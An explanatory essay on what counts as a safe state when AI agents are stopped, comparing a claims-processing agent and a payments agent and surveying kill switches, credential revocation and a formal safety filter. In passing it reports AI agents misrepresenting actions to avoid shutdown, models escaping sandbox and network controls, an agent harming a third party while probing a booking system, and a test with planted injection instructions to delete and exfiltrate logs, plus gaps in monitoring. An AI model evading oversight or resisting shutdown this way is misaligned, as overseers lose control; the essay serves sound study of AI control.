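# What Counts as a Safe State When an AI System Is Stopped: Document Processing and Payments Compared

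## What happens to the work when an AI system is stopped

In safety engineering, a safe state is a condition in which a machine or industrial process can remain without posing an unreasonable risk of harm. Engineers define that condition in advance so that operators and automatic controls can bring the equipment to it when something goes wrong. The idea now applies to AI because organisations use AI systems for work such as updating records or paying bills, and someone may stop a system partway through. Whether that leaves the work in a safe condition depends a good deal on what the work was.

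Suppose an insurance company stops two AI systems after a security alert. One copies names, dates and amounts from scanned claim forms into a database. It has finished 312 of 500 forms and is halfway through form 313. The other sends payment instructions to the company's bank for approved supplier invoices. It has sent instructions for 25 of 40 invoices. The bank has confirmed 22 of those instructions but has not answered about the other three.

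The stop has delayed the claims work but done little other harm, at least if nobody has yet acted on the 312 finished rows. All 500 scans are still in their folder, so a clerk can delete the half-finished row for form 313 and have the form read again.

The payments are harder to sort out. Fifteen invoices are unpaid. Twenty-two payments are with the bank, including any that should not have been sent. The bank may be processing the remaining three, may have rejected them, or may never have received them. If staff send these three again, they may pay the suppliers twice, but if they don't, the suppliers may get nothing. This is called an unknown outcome, because the sender cannot tell whether an action took effect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with purchases, which may already have gone through by the time the agent's request times out.

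### The agent and the software around it

Both of the insurer's systems are AI agents, which are AI models connected to software tools so that they can take actions as well as produce text. Here the model is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and the tools might include a database, a web browser, an email account or a connection to a bank. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other national cyber agencies, also lists external data sources and stored memory among an agent's usual components. Each agent is part of a workflow, the linked steps that software or people carry out to complete one piece of work. The claims workflow begins when a customer posts a form and ends when the insurer settles or refuses the claim, and the agent handles only some of the steps in the middle.

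The model itself never touches the database or the bank. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, points out that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and that whether the email is sent depends on the program that holds the account. In this process, known as a tool call, the model writes the request, the surrounding program carries it out using its own passwords and digital keys, the outside system does what the program asked, and a result returns to the model, which then decides what to do next.

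A stop can come between any two of these steps. If it comes before the program has acted on the request, nothing has happened yet. If it comes after the bank has received the instruction, the payment may be an in-flight action, meaning one that has been sent to another system but whose result has not come back. The insurer's three unanswered payments are in this position. The claims agent also makes tool calls, but they write to a database that the insurer owns and can inspect, so an unfinished call is easy to find.

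### What a stop can act on

A stop can act on the model, the agent's permissions, or the effects the agent has already caused elsewhere. The usual shutdown tools deal with the first two.

Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent: the model's output, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the electricity supply. None of these guarantees a complete stop. If the model stops producing output, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If someone cuts access to one tool, the program may retry or find another route. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to its other users, and the program can start again on another machine. The provider, which supplies the model, typically controls the model and its servers, while the deployer, the organisation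 using the model in its work, typically controls the connections to tools. So the insurer in the example could cut its agents off from the bank and the database within minutes, but it could not switch off the model.

Most deployers would therefore act on the agent's permissions, and companies now sell tools for doing so quickly. One commercial product described in Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, explains that once an administrator has disabled an agent's record, its linked application and its authorisation server, the agent cannot obtain new access tokens (temporary credentials that let it into other systems). But tokens it already holds remain valid until they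 expire, unless the administrator revokes them separately. An insurer that disabled its payments agent without revoking its tokens might leave it with access to the bank until they expired.

Even if the insurer does everything right, and by one minute past ten the model has stopped and every token is invalid, the 22 confirmed payments and the three unanswered ones are unchanged. *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to Your Business Account Instantly*, a guide by the business-banking company Meow to its own product, describes two cases. Where the account holder must approve each payment, prepared payments wait in a queue after the agent loses access, and a person can approve or discard them. Where the agent pays on its own authority, a payment it submitted before the cut-off may still complete, depending on timing. There is little reason to doubt this last point, since admitting it is against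 Meow's interest.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain more exactly how a stop can look complete when it isn't. In their example, an agent's work has placed a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. The person in charge then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees its process exit. All three observations are accurate, but the queue had already accepted the message, so a worker program elsewhere can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real transaction. In Zhu and Wang's small test of this situation, neither cancelling the task nor withdrawing the agent's authority at its source kept the late transaction out. When they also placed a barrier at the receiving system, the transaction was rejected. The runs were simulated, with no real outside provider, so they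 show how the failure works but not how common it is. They do suggest that an organisation needs the cooperation of the receiving system to keep late effects out, and for a payment that system belongs to a bank.

Stopping an agent can also trigger new activity. The agent may have scheduled future tasks or handed work to other agents, and *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program configured to start a task when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. Lu recommends keeping a record of everything the agent starts and disabling the signal-triggered task before stopping the agent, though she adds that a shutdown cannot necessarily undo effects in another organisation's systems.

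An agent's actions can affect people who had nothing to do with it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waitlist while testing what it could do in a booking system. When its user asked it to undo the change, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. Stopping the agent after the removal would not have restored it either.

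### Three kinds of stop

Machine builders have long recognized more than one way to stop a machine. Their main reference, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1 for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Stop Categories*, by the robot maker Universal Robots, describes them. Category 0 removes power immediately. Category 1 keeps the power on until the machine has come to an orderly halt, then removes it. Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

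No stop category is safest in general. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that freezing a legged robot in mid-stride may make it fall, and that cutting power can release a load the machine was holding. An emergency stop in an ordinary robot cell cuts power to the motors, but *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes deliberately keeping the power on while a walking robot comes to a standstill. Perez describes how halting a chemical plant abruptly can release the heat and pressure that the running process was holding in check, which is why operators shut a plant down in stages. *ARC-2* (2026), which applies the scheme to AI systems, bases the choice of category on a risk assessment and never on a default.

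The three categories carry over to AI agents fairly well. An immediate stop cuts off the agent's ability to act, whatever it is doing at the time. A controlled stop finishes or undoes the current step first. A pause halts the work but leaves the agent's permissions and place in the queue intact so that it can resume later. Trade guidance already makes similar distinctions. TechTarget separates a "hard stop", which ends network connections and revokes keys, from a "session quarantine", which suspends one problematic thread or transaction queue without crashing the agent.

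| Kind of stop | Machine equivalent | Claims agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | Category 0 | Form 313 stays half-entered | No new instructions go out; three answers from the bank may arrive with no program running to record them |
| Controlled stop | Category 1 | The agent finishes form 313, then loses access | The agent sends nothing new, waits for the three answers, records them, then loses access |
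| Pause | Category 2 | The agent holds its place at form 313 | The agent holds 15 unsent invoices and still has access to the bank |

A controlled stop will often be best for payments, but it relies on the agent, or at least the program around it, behaving properly for a little longer. If the security alert was about a fraudster feeding the payments agent false invoices, an agent left to finish its current step might send the fraudster one more payment. A pause is worse in that situation because it leaves the agent's access in place. The machinery standard reflects a similar concern. According to *Physical AI*, emergency stops must generally be category 0 or 1, with narrow exceptions where keeping the power on prevents additional hazards.

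Cutting the power to a robot arm shuts down the dangerous object itself, but a payments agent's dangerous effects are in the bank's systems, which run on the bank's own power and rules. TechTarget suggests that transactions stopped partway might be rolled back with minimal loss. That is reasonable for a row in the insurer's database, but not for money that has left the account.

### Safe states, triggers and shutdown criteria

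A safe state, for an AI agent's work, is a condition of the work and the systems it touches that poses no unreasonable risk of harm for a stated length of time. Because it includes those systems, the definition covers the bank as well as the agent. IEC 61511-1, the standard for process plants, defines a safe state more briefly as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", according to a glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric. That leaves people who know the process to decide what safety requires. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state" but does not define the term.

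A trigger is a measurable event or threshold that starts a stop. Perez explains that in a process plant, sensors feed a logic unit that closes valves when a reading crosses a set limit, and that in a common design, losing power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state. AI agents can have similar triggers. TechTarget's examples include limits on spending and on the rate of requests, and it recommends that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode if it loses contact with its kill switch. The claims agent's trigger might be based on the share of forms that fail a basic check, and the payments agent's on payments to bank details that changed in the past few days.

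Shutdown criteria specify in writing when staff or software must stop a workflow and what state they must leave it in. A kill switch is not enough without a written description of that state. At ten o'clock, the insurer's staff had a way to stop the payments agent but no instructions for the three unanswered payments.

A safe state is hard to specify because it depends on the work the system was doing. An Australian government standard from the Digital Transformation Agency calls for shutdown and rollback mechanisms that can "restore the last known safe state". This is good advice for the claims agent, because the insurer can return the database to its nine o'clock state, lose an hour of copying and start again from the scans. If the insurer did the same with its payment records, it would erase its own evidence of up to 25 instructions that the bank still holds, and the restarted agent might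 send them all again.

A stopped system can be safe before it is ready to resume. *Physical AI* separates removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions in which the task can succeed, and continuing the task. The claims batch is safe as soon as nobody can act on the half-read form, but it may not be ready to restart until someone finds out whether the security alert involves the 312 finished rows.

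The definition includes a length of time because a safe condition can become unsafe even if nobody changes anything. If 187 claim forms wait unread for an hour, no customer will notice. After a week, some of those customers are waiting for money to repair a car or a roof. The 15 unsent invoices are also harmless at first, but later lead to late fees and perhaps to suppliers holding back deliveries. The three unanswered payments can become a problem sooner, since a colleague trying to help could pay them again by hand before lunch. Perez describes a much more serious scenario, in which an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants stay down after the agent is halted, and capacity takes days to return, during which the population has no other supply.

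So a safe state needs an expiry time and a plan for what happens when it runs out. One option is reduced service, which means carrying on with fewer functions, a simpler method or human staff. For the insurer, this could mean two clerks reading urgent claims by hand from the second day. Lu's stricter rule, for services that cannot lapse, requires a trusted replacement to take over before the agent stops.

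The wording of the safe-state definition fits both of the insurer's workflows, but it is less clear that it helps determine what is safe in either. For the claims, a safe state means something like the scans being intact and nobody acting on half-read data. For the payments, it means that staff know whether the bank carried out each instruction sent, which may take days to establish after the agent stops. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats such differences as basic, holding that blocking the risky action should be immediate everywhere while the meaning of a safe state varies by sector. Others could answer that both descriptions are instances of one rule that nobody has yet stated precisely enough, or that an agent is already safe once it can no longer act and the rest is ordinary clean-up.

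## The view that stopping is itself the safe state

On the simplest view, the insurer's staff had already solved the problem by one minute past ten. On this view a single rule covers every case: stop the agent, take away its access and call a person. That person can trace any payment that got no response, as accounts departments did long before they had AI.

### The case for one default

People can apply the rule without knowing what the agent's job involves. A security analyst on a night shift may know nothing about insurance or bank settlement, but she can disable a login, and doing so is much the same for the claims agent as for the payments agent. Letting an agent finish its current step instead would require her to know what the step is and whether finishing it could do harm, and keeping part of a system running would require her to know which part is sound.

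Since the actions are much the same everywhere, software can carry them out. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a commercial product that lets a company's security staff stop a misbehaving agent, prevent it from restarting and cut its network access. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials with a time limit, so that agents don't run indefinitely. However, these credentials expire regardless of what the agent is doing, quite possibly between sending a payment and hearing back from the bank.

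A stop is also fairly easy to test, because the tester only has to check whether the agent can still reach the bank. Judging whether a half-finished batch of claims is in an acceptable condition takes someone who knows claims. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends running shutdown drills before giving agents any system access.

The rule also means people don't have to trust an AI that may have just gone wrong. The six agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got past their controls during internal security tests in July 2026 and compromised another company's systems. An agent like that could refuse an instruction to stop, but revoking its credentials does not depend on its cooperation.

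Perhaps the best argument for the rule concerns incidents whose cause nobody knows yet. At ten o'clock the insurer cannot tell whether the alert points to a fraudster, a software fault or a false alarm, and finding out may take days. The six agencies describe a case in which several agents jointly approve payments, one payment turns out wrong, and the fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused the error. A controlled stop or reduced service relies on part of the system still being sound, and in a case like this nobody knows which part is.

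Rough arithmetic supports stopping first. Suppose an hour's delay to the 15 unsent invoices costs the insurer £50 in staff time, and a fraudulent invoice among them would cost it £20,000. Stopping is cheaper whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 400, and a security alert probably puts it well above that. In general, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of the delay. The case for stopping is so strong here because the delay costs little and the harm has not happened yet. If the fraudulent payment has already gone, stopping no longer saves the £20,000.

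### What official bodies recommend

In May 2026 guidance, the six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States advised operators to configure agents to fail safe, which means falling back to a harmless condition when something goes wrong. They said agents should stop and pass the matter to a human reviewer in uncertain situations.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. Its central demand, quoted in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, is that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent immediately. Because this may take more than stopping the AI process, the NCSC also wants controls that can quickly restrict the agent's network access and break its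 connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also warns against relying solely on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework, since an agent or attacker may get around them. The NCSC intends to replace this interim advice with formal guidance. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt them.

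In the May guidance the agent stops itself when something is uncertain, while in the August advice a person or a separate control stops it from outside. Only an outside stop has all the advantages set out above. An agent that stops itself must first notice that it is uncertain, and the six agencies point out that developers typically train language models to produce answers people rate highly, rather than to recognise the limits of their knowledge. A claims agent that confidently misreads £7,100 as £1,100 will carry on to the next form.

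Written instructions to stop have another weakness. Turner reports the NCSC's concern that an agent on a long task may lose important constraints when its software compresses the context window, the text the model can use at one time. An instruction such as "stop if the supplier's bank details have changed" could be lost this way in the middle of a batch. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions and backing them with technical controls.

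The agencies do not go as far as calling stopping itself the safe state in either document. They want agents that stop and operators who can stop them, but they do not describe the work as safe afterwards. The May guidance also recommends being able to reverse an agent's actions after a task ends, and it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Stopping is almost enough for such tasks, because little of the work is hard to undo. An agent that pays suppliers on its own authority is difficult to reconcile with that advice.

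The last part of the rule, calling a person, also requires someone to be available. The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours, when more staff can watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. If an agent stops at three on a Saturday morning and emails an empty office, it has followed the rule, but nobody will deal with its unanswered payments until Monday.

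### How quickly a stop takes effect

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, introduces a central system that halts the output of a model in the company's own research systems within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how Control Room stops a research job. Each job registers with Control Room, which links it to an approved safety case (a written argument that the job is acceptable to run) and gives it an identifying number. The job sends this number with every request to a model, and the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. When a person or a monitoring program stops the job, Control Room marks the number as stopped and refuses permission at the next check. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, attributes the delay to caching. The system stores recent permissions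 for a short time because it could not otherwise handle the volume of requests, so a job can continue briefly after its permission is withdrawn.

The design closely follows the reasoning behind the default. According to Raj, OpenAI put the check beside the model because researchers' own job code is scattered and changes often, which makes it a poor place for a critical safeguard. If Control Room breaks down, every request for output fails, so a fault in the stopping system also causes a stop.

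The 35 seconds cover only the last part of an intervention. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the clock starts when the instruction reaches Control Room, after someone or something has noticed the problem and decided to act. OpenAI has not published independent test results, how many times it has used the system, or how many false alerts led to a stop. The program surrounding the model also keeps running after the stop, so it could still send a payment that the model had already requested. The insurer could not count on the 35-second figure, because it applies to OpenAI's research systems and not to its customer services. Raj reports that the company has separate ways to take models down in those services.

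An incident two months earlier gives a better idea of the whole interval. In September a research model found a way around the internet restrictions on its training environment. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have assumed the run didn't need to be stopped because it hadn't stopped automatically.

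How much an agent can do in these intervals depends on the work. Suppose a payments agent sends one instruction every five seconds and never runs out of invoices.

| Interval | Length | Payments sent |
|---|---|---|
| Longest delay after a stop instruction reaches Control Room | 35 seconds | 7 |
| Upper limit on the time monitoring took to flag the September breach | 15 minutes | 180 |
| Approximate delay before staff stopped the September run | 2.5 hours | 1,800 |

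This agent would take three minutes and 20 seconds to pay the insurer's batch of 40, so a 15-minute alert would arrive long after the last payment had gone. OpenAI is trying to reduce its 35-second delay to zero, which would prevent at most seven of the payments. An alert after one minute, followed immediately by an order to stop, would prevent 21 of the 40 even with the 35-second delay. The problem could also be worse than these numbers suggest, since an agent that can submit a file of payments may send all 40 with one request. The claims agent could misread forms for the same 15 minutes and leave the insurer with nothing worse than rows to delete, provided that nobody had used them.

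Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews, speaking of commercial kill switches, that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it." Detection is far from reliable even where a company has put a lot of work into it. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, the monitoring never caught half of them and caught only eight every time. The test appeared in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. A fast stop would have made no difference to the attacks that went unnoticed.

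### Objections to the rule

Stopping an agent does not recall the payments it has sent. Tsipursky warns broadband operators in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* that queued changes and delegated tasks can also outlast a stop. A defender of the default can reply that no other rule would recall those payments either, and that stopping keeps the problem from growing. Resolving three unanswered payments may take a morning of phone calls. If the agent had sent payments for the remaining invoices and the bank had failed to answer those too, there would be 18 to resolve.

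This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the stop was pointless, but a less convincing defence of calling the result safe, because people behave differently once they hear that word. A manager who learns at one minute past ten that the payments system is in a safe state may reasonably turn to something else, and then nobody rings the bank. The defender could at least make sure the bank's answers are recorded, by amending the rule so that the agent loses its permission to send payments while the surrounding program keeps its permission to read replies. That would probably work, but somebody who knows how the bank reports results would have to set up the two permissions separately beforehand, and the rule was supposed to need no knowledge of payments.

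Stopping can also interrupt work that had nothing wrong with it. In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain that an operator can intervene narrowly or broadly at any level of the system, for example by blocking one network address or many, or by disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre. A broader intervention may cause more disruption. They advise asking where the incident is coming from, which is the least disruptive intervention that will halt it, who controls that intervention, and how to verify that it worked.

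It is hard to choose the least disruptive stop without knowing where the trouble started. If the insurer's alert came from a false invoice, stopping the payments agent is enough. If it came from a stolen administrator password, the attacker may control the claims agent as well. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that broader, more disruptive action may be justified in a more extensive incident, such as an agent escaping its controlled environment without the deployer noticing. A cautious insurer could stop both agents at ten o'clock and restart the claims work, which can easily wait an hour, once it had ruled out a stolen password. The same caution could cause much more disruption at a hospital or telephone company whose agents shared a login, and IT Brew similarly warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that depend on it.

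The remaining objection is that people find ways around stops that fire too often, as they do when they take the battery out of a kitchen smoke alarm. Suppose the claims agent reads 500 forms a day and a check wrongly stops it once in every 200 forms. Staff would have to restart it two or three times a day, and before long someone would probably raise the threshold or give the agent a second login that the check did not cover. This is a prediction, and it would be easier to judge if companies published their rates of false alerts.

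The sensible reply is to improve the trigger and leave the response alone, since a better check would stop the agent less often without making the stop any weaker. People could also review an alert before the stop happens. OpenAI has described a rule under which an alert pages its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reduces needless stops and still puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But it also lets the suspect activity run for up to half an hour, long enough for the payments agent in the table to send 360 payments. For payments, it would make more sense to stop at once and resume when someone had shown the alert to be false. The claims agent could safely keep running during the check, as long as nobody used the new rows.

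### Stopping and partial service in the same guidance

The six agencies' advice to stop and escalate appears in a short list of recommended defaults that also includes graceful degradation, which means designing agents to "maintain partial functionality even if some functions fail". These two defaults could conflict when a partial failure leaves something unclear, because an agent would stop under the first and keep working under the second.

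The two recommendations are compatible if they apply to different events. The agencies probably intended the agent to carry on with the rest of its work when a known part fails in a way that staff understand, and to stop when nobody understands what is happening. For example, if the service that looks up suppliers' postal addresses goes down, the payments agent can leave the address blank and continue, because the bank does not need it.

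Another way to reconcile them would be to stop the agent and have clerks or simpler software take over the urgent claims. That is a reasonable form of reduced service, but it does not quite match the wording of the guidance, in which the agents themselves keep partial functions.

Either way, someone has to decide which kind of event has occurred, and the guidance has no rule for cases that could be either. The insurer's three unanswered payments are one such case. A designer could treat the bank's silence as a failed function, in which case the agent should set those three aside and send the other 15. She could also treat it as an uncertain scenario, in which case the agent should send nothing until a person has found out why the bank is not answering. Someone who knows payments would want to know why before sending any more money, but would not worry about a missing postal address. Both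 problems may appear in the program's log as the same timeout error.

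## The view that one formal definition can cover every domain

The two timeout errors look alike in the log, but only the one from the bank can lead to a double payment. This can happen if someone resends the request without an idempotency key, a label that lets the bank recognise a repeat. In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping machines and processes within limits, a state is safe if the system cannot get from it to a harmful state, or if the probability of that is below a set threshold. This definition is not specific to claim forms or banks, so in principle it could serve both of the insurer's agents.

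### States, actions and probabilities

A state, in this theory, is a description of the system at one moment, such as "form 313 half-read". An action is something the agent can do in that state. The same action can have different outcomes, so engineers assign a transition probability to each state it might lead to. If the claims agent misreads 2% of forms, the action "read the next form" leads to a correct row with probability 98% and to a wrong row with probability 2%. A state is absorbing if the system never leaves it after entering. Engineers often model permanent harm as an absorbing state.

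The definition has a strict and a lenient version, which classify the insurer's three unanswered payments differently. Under the strict version, a state is safe if harm is unlikely whatever the agent, or whoever has taken over from it, does within their permissions. Under the lenient version, a state is safe if some course of action avoids harm from then on. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) uses the lenient version. Its "safe set" contains every state from which an agent doing its best can avoid failure indefinitely. The three payments pass the lenient test because staff can phone the bank before doing anything else, but they fail the strict test as long as a colleague can resend them by hand.

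### How Baheri and Wei calculate the risk

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, work out the strict version for AI agents. They place a filter between an agent and its tools. The filter has a list of permitted actions for each state and blocks everything else. They aim to put an upper limit on the probability that the agent does irreversible harm within a fixed number of tool calls, without any knowledge of the model inside it.

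An agent's history consists of every prompt, tool call and reply so far, which is too much to analyse, so an engineer picks a few yes/no facts to summarise it. Baheri and Wei's file-system example uses four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has obtained confirmation for the change, and whether it has issued a destructive command. Each of the 16 possible combinations is a state. The method assumes that these facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. If they leave something out, the calculation may be wrong.

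The engineer also lists the unsafe states, which the system cannot leave. The HALT action is permitted in every state. It hands control to a human, and Baheri and Wei assume that it leads to a safe end from every state that is not unsafe.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. With no steps left, the risk V is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in any other. With k steps left, the risk in state s is

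Vₖ(s) = the maximum, over permitted actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Vₖ₋₁(s′)

For each permitted action, the calculation multiplies the probability of each possible next state by the risk from that state with one fewer step, then adds up the results. It then takes the largest total to cover the worst choice any model could make.

An invented example shows how the filter uses this. A supplier's bank details have changed. If the agent pays at once, the money has a 10% chance of going to a fraudster. If it contacts the supplier first, each attempt has a 50% chance of confirming the details, and a payment after confirmation has a 0.1% chance of going to a fraudster. While the filter permits both, the worst-case risk is 10%, since some model might pay at once. If the filter forbids unconfirmed payments, the risk with two steps left is 0.5 × 0.1%, or 0.05%, and it never rises above 0.1% however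 many steps remain.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of past runs. Around the logged frequencies for each pair of state and action they draw a confidence set, a range of probabilities that the logs cannot rule out. With n records, m possible outcomes, R pairs in total and a permitted failure rate δ, the range extends to a distance of

√[(2/n) × ln((2ᵐ − 2) × R/δ)]

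where distance means the sum of the differences across all outcomes. They then run the calculation with the worst probabilities in the range. For an action with two possible outcomes, in a system with 100 pairs and at 95% confidence, 4,000 records leave room for the true probability of harm to be about 3 percentage points higher than the logged one. Forty records leave room for 32.

The agent's own choices determine how often each pair appears in the logs, which could bias the estimate. To avoid this, Baheri and Wei fix the number of records before looking at the logs and discard any surplus. Where there are too few records, they assume the worst outcome on the engineer's list of possible outcomes. The filter therefore blocks an action that nobody has ever logged if it could lead to harm. The guarantee depends on the list being complete, so it would fail if the engineer forgot that a bank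 may not answer.

They prove that, with the chosen confidence in the logs, no model behind the filter has a greater chance of causing a listed harm than the calculated figure. A company can therefore swap one model for another without repeating the work, as long as the environment, tools, permissions, chosen facts and list of harms stay the same.

### Tests of the filter

Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. The filter's calculated limit on risk was 7.2%, eight times the true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They also built new filters from 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the calculated limit every time. The drawback of this caution was that the first filter forbade about half of all possible moves.

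The next test was closer to office work. In a simulated file system, an agent had to make an authorised change to a production directory after obtaining confirmation. The logs held 4,000 runs by a competent scripted agent that never took a dangerous route. A simpler filter, which treated the logged frequencies as exact, calculated a risk of zero because the logs contained no harm. It therefore forbade nothing, and a hostile controller did harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's filter, built from the same logs, prevented all harm while forbidding 4.2% of state-action pairs. A rule that forbade any pair with fewer than ten records was equally safe but forbade 80.2%.

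They then tested seven controllers with the same filter, running each one 150 times. One was the scripted agent, and the other six were Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model, in three sizes and at two randomness settings. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, a file contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, between 0% and 84.7% of runs ended in harm, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 runs did, which puts the average rate below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

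When the model proposed a forbidden command, the filter blocked it and asked the model again, halting only after four blocked commands in a row. With the mid-sized model at its less random setting, task success rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after being blocked the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped. An immediate stop would have ended those runs safely but without making the change.

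These are good results for a small system. The models were small too, with at most 7 billion parameters, and a stronger agent might find a route to harm that the four facts do not describe. The guarantee covers a stronger model only within the environment the engineer described. Baheri and Wei used a statistical test to look for missing facts. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test flagged 4 of the 7 pairs it could check. With all four facts in place, it flagged none of 15. They acknowledge that the test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but never that it is adequate.

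### When HALT does not end safely

The assumption about HALT is reasonable for a file system, where little usually happens once the agent stops issuing commands, but it can fail badly for payments. Even in a file system, a cancelled run can still take effect, as *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports of some agent frameworks.

Suppose the payments agent halts with 200 instructions outstanding, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. If nobody intervenes, the chance that at least one wrong payment settles is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and on average four will. Baheri and Wei assume that the risk after HALT is zero. They point out that a filter permitting only HALT always meets the limit, and call it "safe and useless". In this example the filter would not be safe, because wrong payments could still settle after the halt.

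Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one corrupted supplier file could spoil the whole batch. If all 200 payments were right or wrong together, the chance of any harm would fall to 2%, but the harm would be 200 wrong payments. The average number of wrong payments is four whether errors are independent or occur together. A limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state would favour the case where they occur together, which many insurers would consider much worse. The list of harms therefore probably needs to include amounts as well as events.

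A defender could keep the assumption by listing "wrong instruction sent" as an unsafe state, which would place the harm before the halt. But identifying that state would have to rely on the agent's history, which does not show which instructions are wrong. The definition would also treat payments as lost when the bank might still be able to cancel them before finality, the point after which the sender cannot revoke them.

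A better reply is to add "instruction outstanding" to the facts. HALT would then lead to a recovery state in which staff or software ask the bank about each instruction, cancel what they can and record the answers. The system would reach a safe end only when no instruction was outstanding. The backwards calculation would still work, because it can treat HALT like any other action with uncertain results.

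This change removes the assurance that some filter will always meet the limit. HALT must be available in every state, so the worst-case risk in a state is at least the risk of halting there. Once an agent has 200 instructions outstanding, no filter can bring the risk below that level. The filter has to act earlier, by capping how many instructions the agent may have outstanding at once. If 2% of instructions were wrong, none of the wrong ones could be recovered and the limit on risk were 5%, the cap would be two. If staff could catch half of the wrong ones in time, it would be five.

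The engineer would also need logs of past recoveries, and a company that rarely halts its payments agent may have only a few dozen. Baheri and Wei count steps by the agent's tool calls, but a bank keeps settling payments when the agent is making none, so the facts would have to include the time, or at least whether the bank's cut-off had passed.

If the claims agent halts after copying 200 forms, each with a 2% chance of a misreading, there is again a 98% chance that at least one row is wrong. Stopping there would still be safe as long as nobody had used the rows. The calculation gives the same result in both cases, so distinguishing them requires someone who knows the work to supply the facts and the harms.

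| What a person has to supply | Claims agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that describe the state | Whether the scans are intact; whether anyone has used the new rows | How many instructions are outstanding; whether the supplier has confirmed its bank details |
| Harms | A customer receives the wrong settlement | The wrong account receives money; a supplier receives the same money twice |
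| Where HALT leads | To a safe end, if nobody has used the rows | To recovery, until the bank has accounted for every instruction |

### Fallback actions

If HALT starts a recovery, someone has to decide what the recovery consists of. Pandya and colleagues build that decision into the safety mechanism. Their guardrail has a monitor that predicts whether the agent could still avoid failure after a proposed action, and a fallback policy that substitutes a safer action if the agent could not. They object that most guardrails for AI agents only refuse, which can itself cause harm. For example, an agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle causes a crash.

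In a simulated driving task, the fallback policy reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A reference version with perfect information about the road succeeded in 85.2%. Another test compared guardrails that intervened only when they detected danger. One that could only stop the car had the lowest failure rate, but this was because the simulation ended when the car stopped. It got the car to its goal no more often than the unprotected models did. The scoring had the same flaw as the assumption about HALT, since it counted a car halted at speed in front of an obstacle as not having crashed.

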